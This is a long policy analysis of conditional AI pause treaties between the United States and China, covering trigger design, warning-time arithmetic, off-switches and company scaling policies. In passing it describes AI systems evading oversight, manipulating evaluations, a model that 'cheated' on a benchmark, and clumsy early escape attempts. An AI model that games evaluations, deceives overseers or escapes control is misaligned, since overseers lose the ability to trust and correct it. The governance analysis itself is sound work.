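Two countries can sometimes move faster. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their treaty on intermediate-range missiles in December 1987, and it entered into force within six months. But they had begun negotiating in 1981, and the talks had collapsed for more than a year. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force, partly because neither the United States nor China has ratified it.

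Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that warnings from technology companies require urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Koh was the State Department's chief lawyer under President Obama. An American president has several legal options, and the faster ones are generally easier to abandon.

A formal treaty needs the support of two thirds of the Senate. The president can make an executive agreement without a Senate vote, and it also binds the country under international law. A political commitment, such as a joint statement with Xi, has no legal force but can take effect the day the two leaders announce it. The UN Security Council can also adopt a resolution that binds every member state, including those that never agreed to it, but any permanent member, including the United States and China, can veto it.

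Even a treaty, the slowest option, gives limited protection against a government changing its mind. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, although the Senate had approved it by 88 votes to 2. For an AI trigger, the most practical approach is probably a joint statement followed by a treaty. The statement could name the warning signs at once, while negotiators worked on inspections and penalties.

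### What the two governments have agreed

According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials thought the talks would be useful even without a deal, because Washington could learn something about China's advances and vulnerabilities.

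Before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, Trump said that "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI, would be a big topic, but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). On 25 September the White House nevertheless announced a new Super Intelligence Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with its next session due by November, and a new communication channel for AI incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day in nearly identical words, except that it wrote "AI" where the White House had written "SI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)).

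Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the channel is meant to let either side promptly warn the other about a serious incident. He also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet that quotes him directly. Shared testing methods would be useful for a trigger, since each government would have to accept the other's findings. But EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that by 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

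Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said they should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting includes this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

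During the same trip, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Back in Washington on 20 November, he told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to set up "joint guardrails" for AI because the technology "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details.

These remarks can be reconciled if Trump objects to global institutions but not to a deal between two powers. In that case he would reject the UN route that the red-lines campaign favours, but might still agree to a trigger with Xi alone. China has shown more interest in institutions. In July 2025 it became the first major power to formally propose an international body for AI, according to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law. But a government can support a new body without accepting a duty to halt,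 and neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly accepted such a duty in any of these exchanges.

The rivalry over technology has continued during the talks. The American rule restricting Chinese companies' access to computing power in foreign data centres took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A government that sees its lead as a defence will value a joint pause at less than 3.

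Military talks give some idea of how quickly the United States and China turn a shared interest into a written agreement. After Xi's September visit, Beijing revealed that the two armed forces were preparing a memorandum on preventing accidents. Progress was slow, and the memorandum was still unfinished in early December, days before Trump and Xi's fourth meeting of the year (The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026)). The two militaries already have regular working groups on unsafe encounters and crisis communications, so talks on an AI trigger would start with much less groundwork.

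Beijing may soon have to respond to a dangerous Chinese model. According to *China's Mythos Moment*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese policy and technology, the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos led the White House to set up what amounted to compulsory approval for frontier models. In June a co-founder of the Chinese company Z.ai predicted that China would match Mythos by the end of the year. If Chinese regulators then restricted such a model, Washington would have some evidence that Beijing is willing to hold back a leading Chinese company.

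### Warning signs without trust

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026), a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, argues that the two governments can agree on a trigger without trusting each other. She starts from the same problem as the table, that restraint is rational only for a government that is confident the other side is restrained too. She doesn't expect Washington and Beijing to agree on privacy, censorship or military uses of AI, and wants them to leave those subjects out. They share an interest in avoiding catastrophe, because neither would gain from systems that replicate by themselves, speed up the building of their successors, evade oversight or enable biological attacks.

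She thinks waiting for such abilities to appear would be a mistake, so she would have the governments agree on earlier signs. Her examples include rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations, rapid progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities, and unusual increases in computing power. Practices that make it much harder for people to see what AI systems are doing would also count. If a dangerous capability seemed, based on these signs, to be approaching faster than the safeguards, specified development steps would slow or stop.

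These signs are closer to a usable trigger than Barten's "too close to loss of control", because inspectors could look for each one. They still lack numbers, so negotiators would have to decide how fast is "rapid", and METR's difficulties with GPT-5.6 Sol show how much a measurement can depend on the scoring rule.

Earlier signs are also harder to agree on. Some of Wagman's signs may already be present, since GPT-5.6 Sol has cheated and AI has probably contributed to Anthropic's faster progress. A treaty with these triggers might therefore restrict companies as soon as it took effect. It would give more warning than a treaty with a distant trigger, but the governments would lose the two advantages of signing early, which are giving up little at first and not knowing who would have to stop.

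Wagman concedes that perfect verification is impossible. She writes that the aim is to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that compliance becomes the rational choice, which is the condition that *pF* exceed 1. Her experience is in financial crime, and she chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. The task force cannot fine a country, but it publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere then treat business with those countries as risky.

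An AI version might warn chip suppliers or cloud companies against dealing with a country that refused inspections. This would probably work better against a smaller state than against the United States or China, which are both big enough that other countries would hesitate to cut them off. The United States also already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so it has fewer new penalties to threaten.

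### Whether a trigger needs China at all

The United States could pause alone, without China's agreement, if its lead were large enough. ChinaTalk examined this possibility in December 2026 and estimated that Chinese AI was about six to seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not follow American work.

The smaller figure comes mainly from Epoch AI, which compares the release dates of models with similar abilities and finds an average gap of about seven months. The larger one builds on an estimate by the think tank IFP. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. From the historical relationship between computing power and capability, IFP infers that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. (The twelvefold yearly growth in effective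 compute gives the same answer, since a factor of 16 is about 13 months of growth at that rate.)

IFP estimates that Chinese companies recover about six and a half of those months through distillation, or training a model on a more capable model's answers. ChinaTalk thinks they gain somewhat more, because they also copy proven methods, buy training data more cheaply once it is no longer new, and sometimes steal secrets. It calls all of this "drafting", the cycling term for saving energy by riding behind another rider.

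If the leader slows down, the follower has less to learn from. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, their Chinese rivals would also get it about six months later, so the gap might hardly change. By the calculation above, American laboratories that gave up half their computing power would lose only about three months of their lead. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would not necessarily need an agreement with China in order to regulate.

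The size of the American lead is uncertain, and *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports estimates from three to nine months. A joint assessment by the American and British governments put Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, about six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations. Epoch's method may understate the lead, because OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models internally for months before release. ChinaTalk would add about two months for this, which would put the lead closer to nine months than to the six or seven in its summary.

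ChinaTalk is unconvinced by another objection, that computing power is a poor guide to Chinese companies' progress because they have learned to do more with less of it. Laboratories with more chips can run more experiments and should find more improvements. Chinese inventions are also fewer than American ones, and they spread to American companies.

In the LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) object to using the current gap at all. They argue that what matters for a slowdown is how large the gap would become, which depends on how much of China's ability is homegrown and how much comes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training material and espionage. ChinaTalk addresses much the same question, but its answer rests on a small amount of evidence about distillation, including experiments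 by the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Recent delays in China give some support to the idea that its companies depend on American inputs. Z.ai has missed the schedule for its next flagship model, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, and Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all the computing power it rents overseas (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). These accounts come from anonymous sources, and Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3 owes its performance to distillation. Anthropic also argues that China depends on American inputs, but it sells competing models and has an interest in tighter controls.

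The crackdown would also change the case for the United States slowing down alone. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. If the defences hold, the American lead should grow towards 13 months or more. But Chinese companies would then rely mostly on their own work, so an American slowdown would do less to slow them.

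A long American halt could still erase the American lead. ChinaTalk considered limits on computing power or research methods, and delayed releases, all of which let the leader keep advancing. If American companies stopped completely, Chinese companies could keep learning from the last American models until they caught up, and then continue with their own research. The stops at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 lasted weeks, much less than any of these estimates of the gap. Finke's proposed agreement would last five years, far longer than any estimate of the American lead.

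## The argument that a conditional pause comes too late

Even if Washington and Beijing agreed on a trigger, it would be useless if AI became dangerous before they could act on it. Many supporters of an unconditional halt expect this. They argue that nobody can know in advance what level of capability is dangerous, that capability can jump or grow unnoticed inside a company, and that the pressure to continue is strongest when a model meets the trigger. Detecting the crossing, agreeing on a response and stopping the work would then take months that governments might not have. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose draft treaty bans large training runs outright, has made this case most fully.

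### Where the danger begins

In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on MIRI's proposal, Scher (2025) compares AI development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. The driver knows the edge is getting closer but can't see it, so he should probably brake now. Scher and colleagues write in the draft proposal that researchers can't reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities, so governments should set conservative limits. PauseAI admits in *Mitigating pause failures* that the same problem makes its own proposed cap on capabilities tricky to enforce.

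The cliff comparison assumes that danger begins suddenly. If danger rose gradually, developers would run into more and more trouble and could stop partway. Barten hopes for gradual progress of this kind. Nobody has shown whether the danger would be sudden or gradual, but a government that can't tell has more reason to prepare for sudden danger, because mistaking sudden danger for gradual danger is worse than the reverse.

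Simeon Campos, who had been studying nuclear safety standards, made a related argument when the first scaling policies appeared. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023), he points out that engineers understand how nuclear plants fail well enough to show that a plant has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a large catastrophe. Nobody understands AI models well enough to rule out much about them.

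Campos complains that the company thresholds describe symptoms of risk, such as how much a model helps people with a life sciences degree to build a weapon, rather than how likely a disaster is or how bad it would be. He asks whether it would be acceptable if the model helped only 10 percent of those people, and finds no basis in the policies for an answer. He would prefer a limit such as a 0.1 percent chance of killing more than 1 percent of humanity. Without one, a company can't know whether a model that reaches its threshold is still safe or already too dangerous.

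Campos suspected that models at Anthropic's ASL-3 level would already be too dangerous. He informally polled some forecasters and AI safety researchers he knew, who probably shared many of his worries, and their estimates of the chance that such a system would cause human extinction ran as high as 5 percent a year. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 and no catastrophe has followed, but this is weak evidence against the estimates, because even at 5 percent a year the chance of getting through the next 19 months safely would have been about 92 percent.

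### Jumps and hidden growth

Scher and colleagues accept that if training methods improved exactly threefold each year, governments would have plenty of warning that an agreement was becoming unstable. But they worry about sudden inventions, such as a much better way of using computing power for inference or fine-tuning, which might raise the abilities of existing models with little notice.

They also fear that recursive self-improvement could produce far more capable systems within months or a few years. When they wrote in 2025, some independent experts' median predictions for automating AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033.

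A jump in capability is harder to see when it happens inside a company. OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models internally for months before release, so an institute that tests only released models starts late. The treaty that Barten and his co-authors proposed in 2025 largely avoids this problem because the institutes would test models during training, though their tests can still miss a dangerous ability.

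A pause triggered at the dangerous capability level would always come too late, because the dangerous model would already exist. Any workable trigger therefore has to be set below that level, and the dispute is about how far below.

### Pressure when the trigger is met

The more capable AI becomes, the more money a halt would cost. According to *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, the incentive to keep building will be intense by the time AI matches people, and industry lobbyists will fight a pause. Scher compares AI with the ozone-damaging chemicals phased out under the 1987 Montreal Protocol. The market for those chemicals was worth around $10 billion, while Nvidia's shares alone were worth $4 trillion in August 2025. A market and a company's share value aren't directly comparable, and Scher puts the real difference at something like thirtyfold.

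The evidence may also be easy to dismiss. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence won't destroy a tenth of the planet. It predicts that early escape attempts will be rare, clumsy and confined to laboratories, and that each will be only slightly more competent than the last and so will hardly count as news. It adds that developers have reasons to play down what they see, even to themselves, so experts will never fully agree on what any incident means.

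A real disaster might not lead to a pause either. If a terrorist used AI to start a pandemic, companies could argue that they needed to build better AI quickly to defend against the next one. The website also notes that governments have done little to restrict research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though experts still debate whether COVID-19 began with a laboratory accident.

The events of 2026 only partly fit this account. The July breach at Hugging Face led to calls for a slowdown and talks between governments, but no government ordered anyone to stop. Fear also grows as the danger approaches, which favors a pause. In the game between the United States and China, a shared belief that racing carried more than a 1 percent chance of disaster was enough to make a joint pause stable. The pressure to continue will probably peak at the trigger, but so will the willingness to stop, and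 it is hard to say which will be stronger.

### A formula for the timing

Let *W* be the warning time, *D* the time needed to detect that a model has met the trigger, *C* the time governments need to decide, and *H* the time it takes to stop the work everywhere and confirm that it has stopped. The pause arrives in time only if

*W* > *D* + *C* + *H*

If the trigger lies *n* doublings of capability below the dangerous level, and capability doubles every *T* months, the warning time is *n* × *T* months.

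The best-known estimates of *T* come from METR's time horizon. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR calculated that the horizon of frontier models had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time are longer. In May 2026 the British institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave 4.2 months, based on the tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, and in June Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave roughly four months. These figures measure growth in the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that models can complete, and nobody has shown that danger grows at the same rate.

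Suppose a treaty is in force and its trigger is a time horizon of 24 hours. Suppose also that AI becomes dangerous three doublings later, at 192 hours, or nearly five working weeks of human labour, and that governments need three months to detect that the trigger has been met, two to decide and three to halt development, a total of eight months. If the time horizon doubles every four months, governments have 12 months of warning and a margin of four months. If it doubles every 89 days, they have about 8.8 months of warning and a margin of just over three weeks. All the assumed numbers except the doubling times are illustrative.

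| Illustrative case | Months needed | Warning at four-month doubling | Margin | Warning at 89-day doubling | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty in force | 8 | 12 | 4 | 8.8 | 0.8 |
| Capability jumps two doublings just after the trigger | 8 | 4 | −4 | 2.9 | −5.1 |
| States open a treaty for signature only at the trigger, and it takes 20 months to enter into force | 28 | 12 | −16 | 8.8 | −19.2 |

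The 20 months in the last row is the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty took to enter into force after it opened for signature, and leaves out the years of negotiation. If time horizons double every four months, states that want 28 months of warning need a trigger seven doublings below the dangerous level, at a time horizon of an hour and a half. METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was 11.3 hours, so models have already passed that trigger. Without a treaty in force, a conditional pause with enough warning would therefore amount to an immediate halt.

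Supporters of an immediate halt face the same delay. MIRI's draft treaty also needs signatures, inspectors and a chip register before it can stop any AI development. If states would sign a conditional treaty two years sooner than an unconditional one, it might protect people earlier, provided its trigger was low enough. The comparison depends on how much easier a conditional treaty is to sign, and governments have so far signed neither kind.

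The eight months may be too long or too short. After only a few days of testing, OpenAI suspected that GPT-6 Astra might be Critical, and it restricted the model at once. MIRI's draft also sets short deadlines, such as five days for a government to answer an inquiry, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). But a company acting alone doesn't need to convince anyone else. METR needed more than two months to publish a review of Anthropic's February risk report. Four months after the Hugging Face breach, governments were still only talking.

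### Whether any official body has declared the trigger met

Barten wrote in November 2024 that all existing AI was far below the level of loss of control. As of early December 2026, no government or AI safety institute appears to have declared otherwise. The closest finding is OpenAI's designation of Astra as Critical, but OpenAI is a company and the threshold concerned cyberattacks. METR, also not an official body, judged in June that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement.

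This silence is weak evidence that AI is still far from loss of control, because no government has given any institute the job of deciding when AI is too close. Nor has any government said what measurement would show this. Until somebody has that job, *D* has no upper limit, and the formula can't give a result in favour of a pause, whatever the other values are.

### A lower trigger and what it costs

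One reply to the argument that a conditional pause comes too late is to set the trigger lower. In the example, halving it to 12 hours adds four months of warning at the slower rate and about three at the faster one.

A lower trigger also helps if nobody knows where the danger lies, though it doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the dangerous level is equally likely to be anywhere from one to five doublings above the trigger. The average is still three, but with eight months of lags the pause would come too late 25 percent of the time at a four-month doubling and 43 percent at an 89-day doubling. If the trigger were one doubling lower, the pause would never be late at a four-month doubling but would still be late 18 percent of the time at an 89-day doubling.

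A lower trigger would cause more false alarms. Suppose institutes test ten harmless frontier models a year and each has a 5 percent chance of setting off the trigger. The chance of at least one needless halt in a year is then about 40 percent. If a lower trigger raised the chance for each model to 20 percent, the yearly chance would be about 89 percent. After two needless halts, governments might well ignore a third alarm, even if it was real.

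People would also lose benefits, because a halt that began one doubling later would let them use models that handle tasks twice as long while it lasted. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed halt would forgo useful capabilities, give up the American lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They would still allow existing models and narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

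A halt on weaker models might slow safety research too. A commenter under the LessWrong post announcing MIRI's draft considers it a major drawback that the draft would substantially slow practical safety work on present-day kinds of models. Some researchers would go further and pause only when AI can do much of the safety research itself. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would work, because early human-level systems may be too weak to solve the problem or may not be trustworthy, and stronger ones would be more dangerous to use. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* adds that such systems would probably speed up capabilities research even more than safety research, because progress in capabilities is easier to measure.

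As with the burden of proof, the right balance depends mostly on how bad the danger is. MIRI, which fears human extinction, should accept many more false alarms than a government that mainly fears serious cyberattacks.

### Earlier signs

Governments could also watch for something that changes before danger appears, such as the share of AI research that AI systems do. Shlomit Wagman's proposed warning signs include rapid growth in this share. The share directly measures the feedback loop that Scher and colleagues fear, and tracking it doesn't require anyone to build a dangerous model first.

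The share of research done by AI also affects whether inspectors can verify a halt. Scher counts about 1,000 to 2,000 technical staff at the top AI companies, and perhaps 100,000 people including those at hardware firms and others with relevant skills. Inspectors could keep track of that many people, partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Once AI does most of the research, inspectors would have to find out whether anyone anywhere was running models on research tasks, which looks much harder to Scher. A trigger based on this share should therefore take effect while people still do most of the work.

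An early indicator can still rise quickly. If AI did 25 percent of a company's research and that share doubled every four months, it would reach 100 percent in eight months, exactly the time governments need in the example. A trigger at about 6 percent would give them 16 months, but small shares are hard to measure, and companies have to judge for themselves how much of a project their models did.

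### Slower growth and a ready off-switch

Pacing, the companies' favoured answer, would increase *T*. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that in November 2026 Amodei proposed legislation that might make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. If each doubling in the example needed a new generation of models, three such waits would add at most six to nine months of warning. The gain would be smaller in practice, because companies could keep working with older models during the waits. Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI thinks the waits are too short and that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

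A better-supported reply is to build the means of halting before anyone needs them, as MIRI itself recommends. The "off-switch" described in MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* starts with identifying developers, tracking hardware and confining advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored places. It also includes plans and a chain of command for ordering restrictions. MIRI's summary (2026) of its paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* compares four ways governments could respond to advanced AI. MIRI concludes that the only way to avoid unacceptable risk is to build the ability to restrict AI development and then probably use it for a long halt.

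In the example, if an off-switch were already in place and cut the halting time from three months to two weeks, the margin would rise from four months to 6.5 at the slower rate and from under one month to about 3.3 at the faster rate. Far more importantly, the off-switch would also remove most of the years in the table's last row.

Some of the technology exists in a limited form. Axios reported in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) that the software company MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch", which can stop a single AI agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials the agents need. It is meant for customers controlling their own agents, and it wouldn't stop a laboratory that wanted to continue. A 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, is closer to what a treaty needs. It describes chips that would run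 only with a valid licence, so the issuer could stop the work by refusing to renew the licence.

MIRI's path to a full agreement begins with steps that need little trust. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, and each would begin tracking the chips in its own country. They would then open secure channels between officials and notify each other of major training runs. After that, they would test verification and agree on limits. The existing US-China channel for AI incidents resembles the secure channels in the second step, but neither government has publicly promised to report training runs.

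Preparation also warns potential cheaters. Scher says that if governments knew inspectors would come for their chips in a year, one of them might set up a secret data centre first. Even with an off-switch, officials may be unwilling to use it, in which case they can make *C* as long as they like.

### Reversing the default

Nate Soares, one of MIRI's leaders, objected that scaling policies take continued scaling for granted. In *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), he writes that developers continue by default and the most conscientious give vague conditions for stopping. He would be much less worried if they said they would not scale further unless they really needed to, and specified what would show that need.

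Reversing the default, so that work stops at each agreed checkpoint unless somebody approves the next step, improves the timing a great deal. Slow tests or slow decisions by ministers would then prolong the halt rather than the danger, and *D* and *C* would almost disappear from the formula. Governments could still miss a dangerous model between checkpoints, so the checkpoints would have to be frequent enough to limit that risk.

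But someone has to be able to give a well-founded approval, and Soares doubts that regulators or companies could judge progress on alignment. He considers requiring developers to show that they understand their models, but thinks this would be so hard for a regulator to run that it is mostly not worth pursuing. He would prefer an indefinite halt, with independent actuaries estimating the risk each company creates. Campos suggests a similar but smaller-scale approach, in which a panel of forecasters and risk experts without conflicts of interest would assess models at a company's threshold.

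If no one could approve the next step, a treaty with a reversed default would be an unconditional halt from its first checkpoint. That would solve the timing problem, but a conditional treaty was supposed to be easy to sign because it let development continue until something went wrong. A treaty could reverse the default only above a certain level, as Barten's article does after its trigger, but the trigger would still have to come early enough.

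Lowering the trigger, watching for earlier signs and preparing the means to halt all increase the margin. A treaty that combined them might make a conditional pause come in time if capability grows steadily at recent rates. None of them deals well with a sudden jump in capability, and the first two have greater drawbacks the better they work. MIRI's argument is therefore strong against a distant trigger with no preparations for a halt, which is roughly what Barten's article proposed, and weaker against an early trigger backed by inspectors.

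### Late in effect or late by design

A pause can come too late even if nobody intended it to. Some critics of scaling policies suspect that companies do intend this, but that is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

Campos wrote that scaling policies are "built in a way that allows overselling while underdelivering". He expected companies to push a weak version by arguing that pausing was unrealistic and bad for innovation or for the international race, and he thought policymakers would struggle to tell it from a strong one. He particularly disliked what he called the white knight clause, which lets a company keep scaling because it considers itself safer than its rivals. He pointed out that no company thinks of itself as the bad guy. When Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise in 2026, its reasons were close to what he had predicted.

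In *Lying is cowardice, not strategy*, Connor Leahy and Gabe Alfour, who campaign for a halt, complain that many people in AI safety endorsed scaling policies much more loudly than they voiced their private belief that all progress towards human-level AI should stop. They also say that Amodei used Anthropic's policy to make a moratorium look extreme. Both complaints are about how people used the policies, and a company might use even an honestly written policy in this way.

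Lobbying provides better evidence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, says that Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted only one bill, an industry draft from October 2026. Common Dreams reports that it would have overridden some state laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models except when they posed imminent catastrophic harm. A government that may act only when catastrophe is imminent has almost no warning time, so the bill would have written a late trigger into law. Bullock believes Anthropic's explanation is that the bill was a mistake, and he doesn't find that plausible. Amodei's November proposal would let the government block models it judged unsafe and would set mandatory safety thresholds. Whether Anthropic lobbies for such a law will be a fair test of Bullock's doubts.

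There is also evidence that conditional pauses were not designed to come too late. ARC Evals, which later became METR, said openly that it hoped responsible scaling policies would reliably prevent dangerous situations without unduly burdening developers or preventing development "when it's safe" (*Responsible scaling practices*). This aim clearly favours continuing development for as long as possible, but not into danger.

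Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the idea, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that even early policies made a pause more likely if companies couldn't build protections fast enough, and that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation. He called Leahy and Alfour's post "quite misleading", but agreed in his reply that building AI later and more slowly would reduce the risk of catastrophe. He expected that coordinating such a slowdown would require clearer evidence of risk because it would be costly and politically difficult. Critics answer that clear evidence arrives too late. *AI pause: the case for ASAP* calls the point where people are confident that models are dangerous "very suboptimally late" to start a pause. The two sides can disagree about how much proof is politically necessary without either acting in bad faith.

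Karnofsky's *We're not ready*, written in 2023 while he was promoting scaling policies, calls AI a big exception to his usual view that worries about technology are overblown. It also discloses his financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI. Even Soares, who thought every company's policy inadequate, welcomed it as a first step when companies named conditions for a pause. Barten campaigns to prevent human extinction and had earlier asked for a stricter limit, so it would be odd for him to choose a design meant to protect companies.

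Companies have weakened their own promises and, by Bullock's account, supported a law that would have restricted governments until the last moment, which is considerable evidence that they prefer late triggers. There is little evidence that the people who invented if-then commitments or the conditional treaty intended a pause that would come too late. The companies' preference is mainly a reason not to let them choose a treaty's trigger. Negotiators will still need the companies' data on how quickly capabilities grow, and someone without a stake in the answer will have to check it.

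## The argument that scaling policies and pause demands can converge

People who disagree about where to set a trigger may still agree that there should be one. In October 2023, two people close to the first scaling policies argued that pause campaigners should support the policies for this reason. The hardest test of their argument came on 30 November 2026, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI separately proposed that developers should not pass certain capability levels without adequate safeguards.

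### Pauses with an ending written in

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at MIRI, helped draft the company's responsible scaling policy (RSP). In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), he welcomed the campaign for a pause but complained that it had no coherent policy to offer. He reasoned that anyone who wants a pause and not a permanent stop must have some idea of what would end it. He argued that they could have that condition written into scaling policies, which already set out when a company must stop and what it must do before going on.

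Hubinger sympathised with people who wanted a stop with no end condition, but thought it unrealistic for now. Such a stop would make companies and governments give up something they already had, whereas a scaling policy asks them to give up only what they might gain later. An immediate stop would also give campaigners no early successes to build on.

He described how the policies might lead to safety. Companies would promise to stop at certain capabilities, and governments would turn the promises into law. While models were weak, companies would rely mainly on tests showing that the models could not take over. Before models became strong enough to try, researchers would have to find a way to show that they understood a model's inner workings well enough to rule out deception. Governments would then require companies to pass that test before going further. A company that failed would have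 to move its people from scaling to research on understanding models.

Three years later, this plan has stalled at the step where governments take over. Several American states have passed laws on frontier models, but these laws mostly require companies to disclose their practices. No developer can yet prove that it understands its models.

Karnofsky conceded more to the pause campaigners in *We're not ready*. If everyone shared his view of the risks, he wrote, governments would enforce a worldwide pause on making AI more capable, on building more of the chips used for large training runs and on research that contributes to either. The pause would end when it was clear how to advance AI somewhat further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and would resume before anyone went beyond that point. He thought this cycle of small advances and pauses might last for decades.

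Karnofsky supported scaling policies because few people shared his view. Some thought the dangers far-fetched, some expected safety research to keep up, and some cared more about keeping the United States ahead of other countries. All of them could still accept that certain findings would justify a pause. They could accept those conditions without ruling out others, so he expected that people could revise the list later. Anthropic revised its conditions, but its largest changes, in October 2024 and February 2026, loosened them.

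Barten reached the same idea from the campaigners' side. His proposed treaty would make the companies' if-then rule a duty of states, a step Hubinger and Karnofsky had left for governments to work out.

### Amodei's proposals for a law

Dario Amodei's proposals changed considerably in the six months before his November essay. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) compared frontier models to aeroplanes and called for a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified outside body would test every model above a compute threshold for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block or reverse a model's release.

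He also wrote that the most powerful systems might soon look less like aeroplanes and more like nuclear material that somebody could turn into a weapon. Governments might then need more aggressive measures, but he thought we shouldn't "get ahead of ourselves". He preferred to design rules for the dangers already emerging and prepare for a faster response to new ones. A conditional pause is one way to prepare, because it settles the response before the danger arrives.

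By September, Amodei wanted frontier companies in democratic countries to slow down. He proposed that they agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stood in the way. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. He said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

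Amodei still thought that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because nobody would have known what to do with the time. He argued that the models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called today's models a "gold mine" for such research and wrote that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Karnofsky already believed in 2023 that researchers could learn a great deal from that year's models. Amodei and the people who signed the 2023 letter may never agree about 2023, but he now accepts their premise that extra time would be valuable.

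A draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked in October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to a Politico report quoted by Merchant (2026) in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*. The harm had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft included "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

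The November essay contains a much stronger rule in the last of its five principles for legislation, which concerns the pace of the whole industry. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), the law could either limit the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable, or prohibit them from training and deploying models that reach a certain capability without appropriate safety measures. Amodei prefers the prohibition because it rewards companies for making models safer rather than only slowing them down, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

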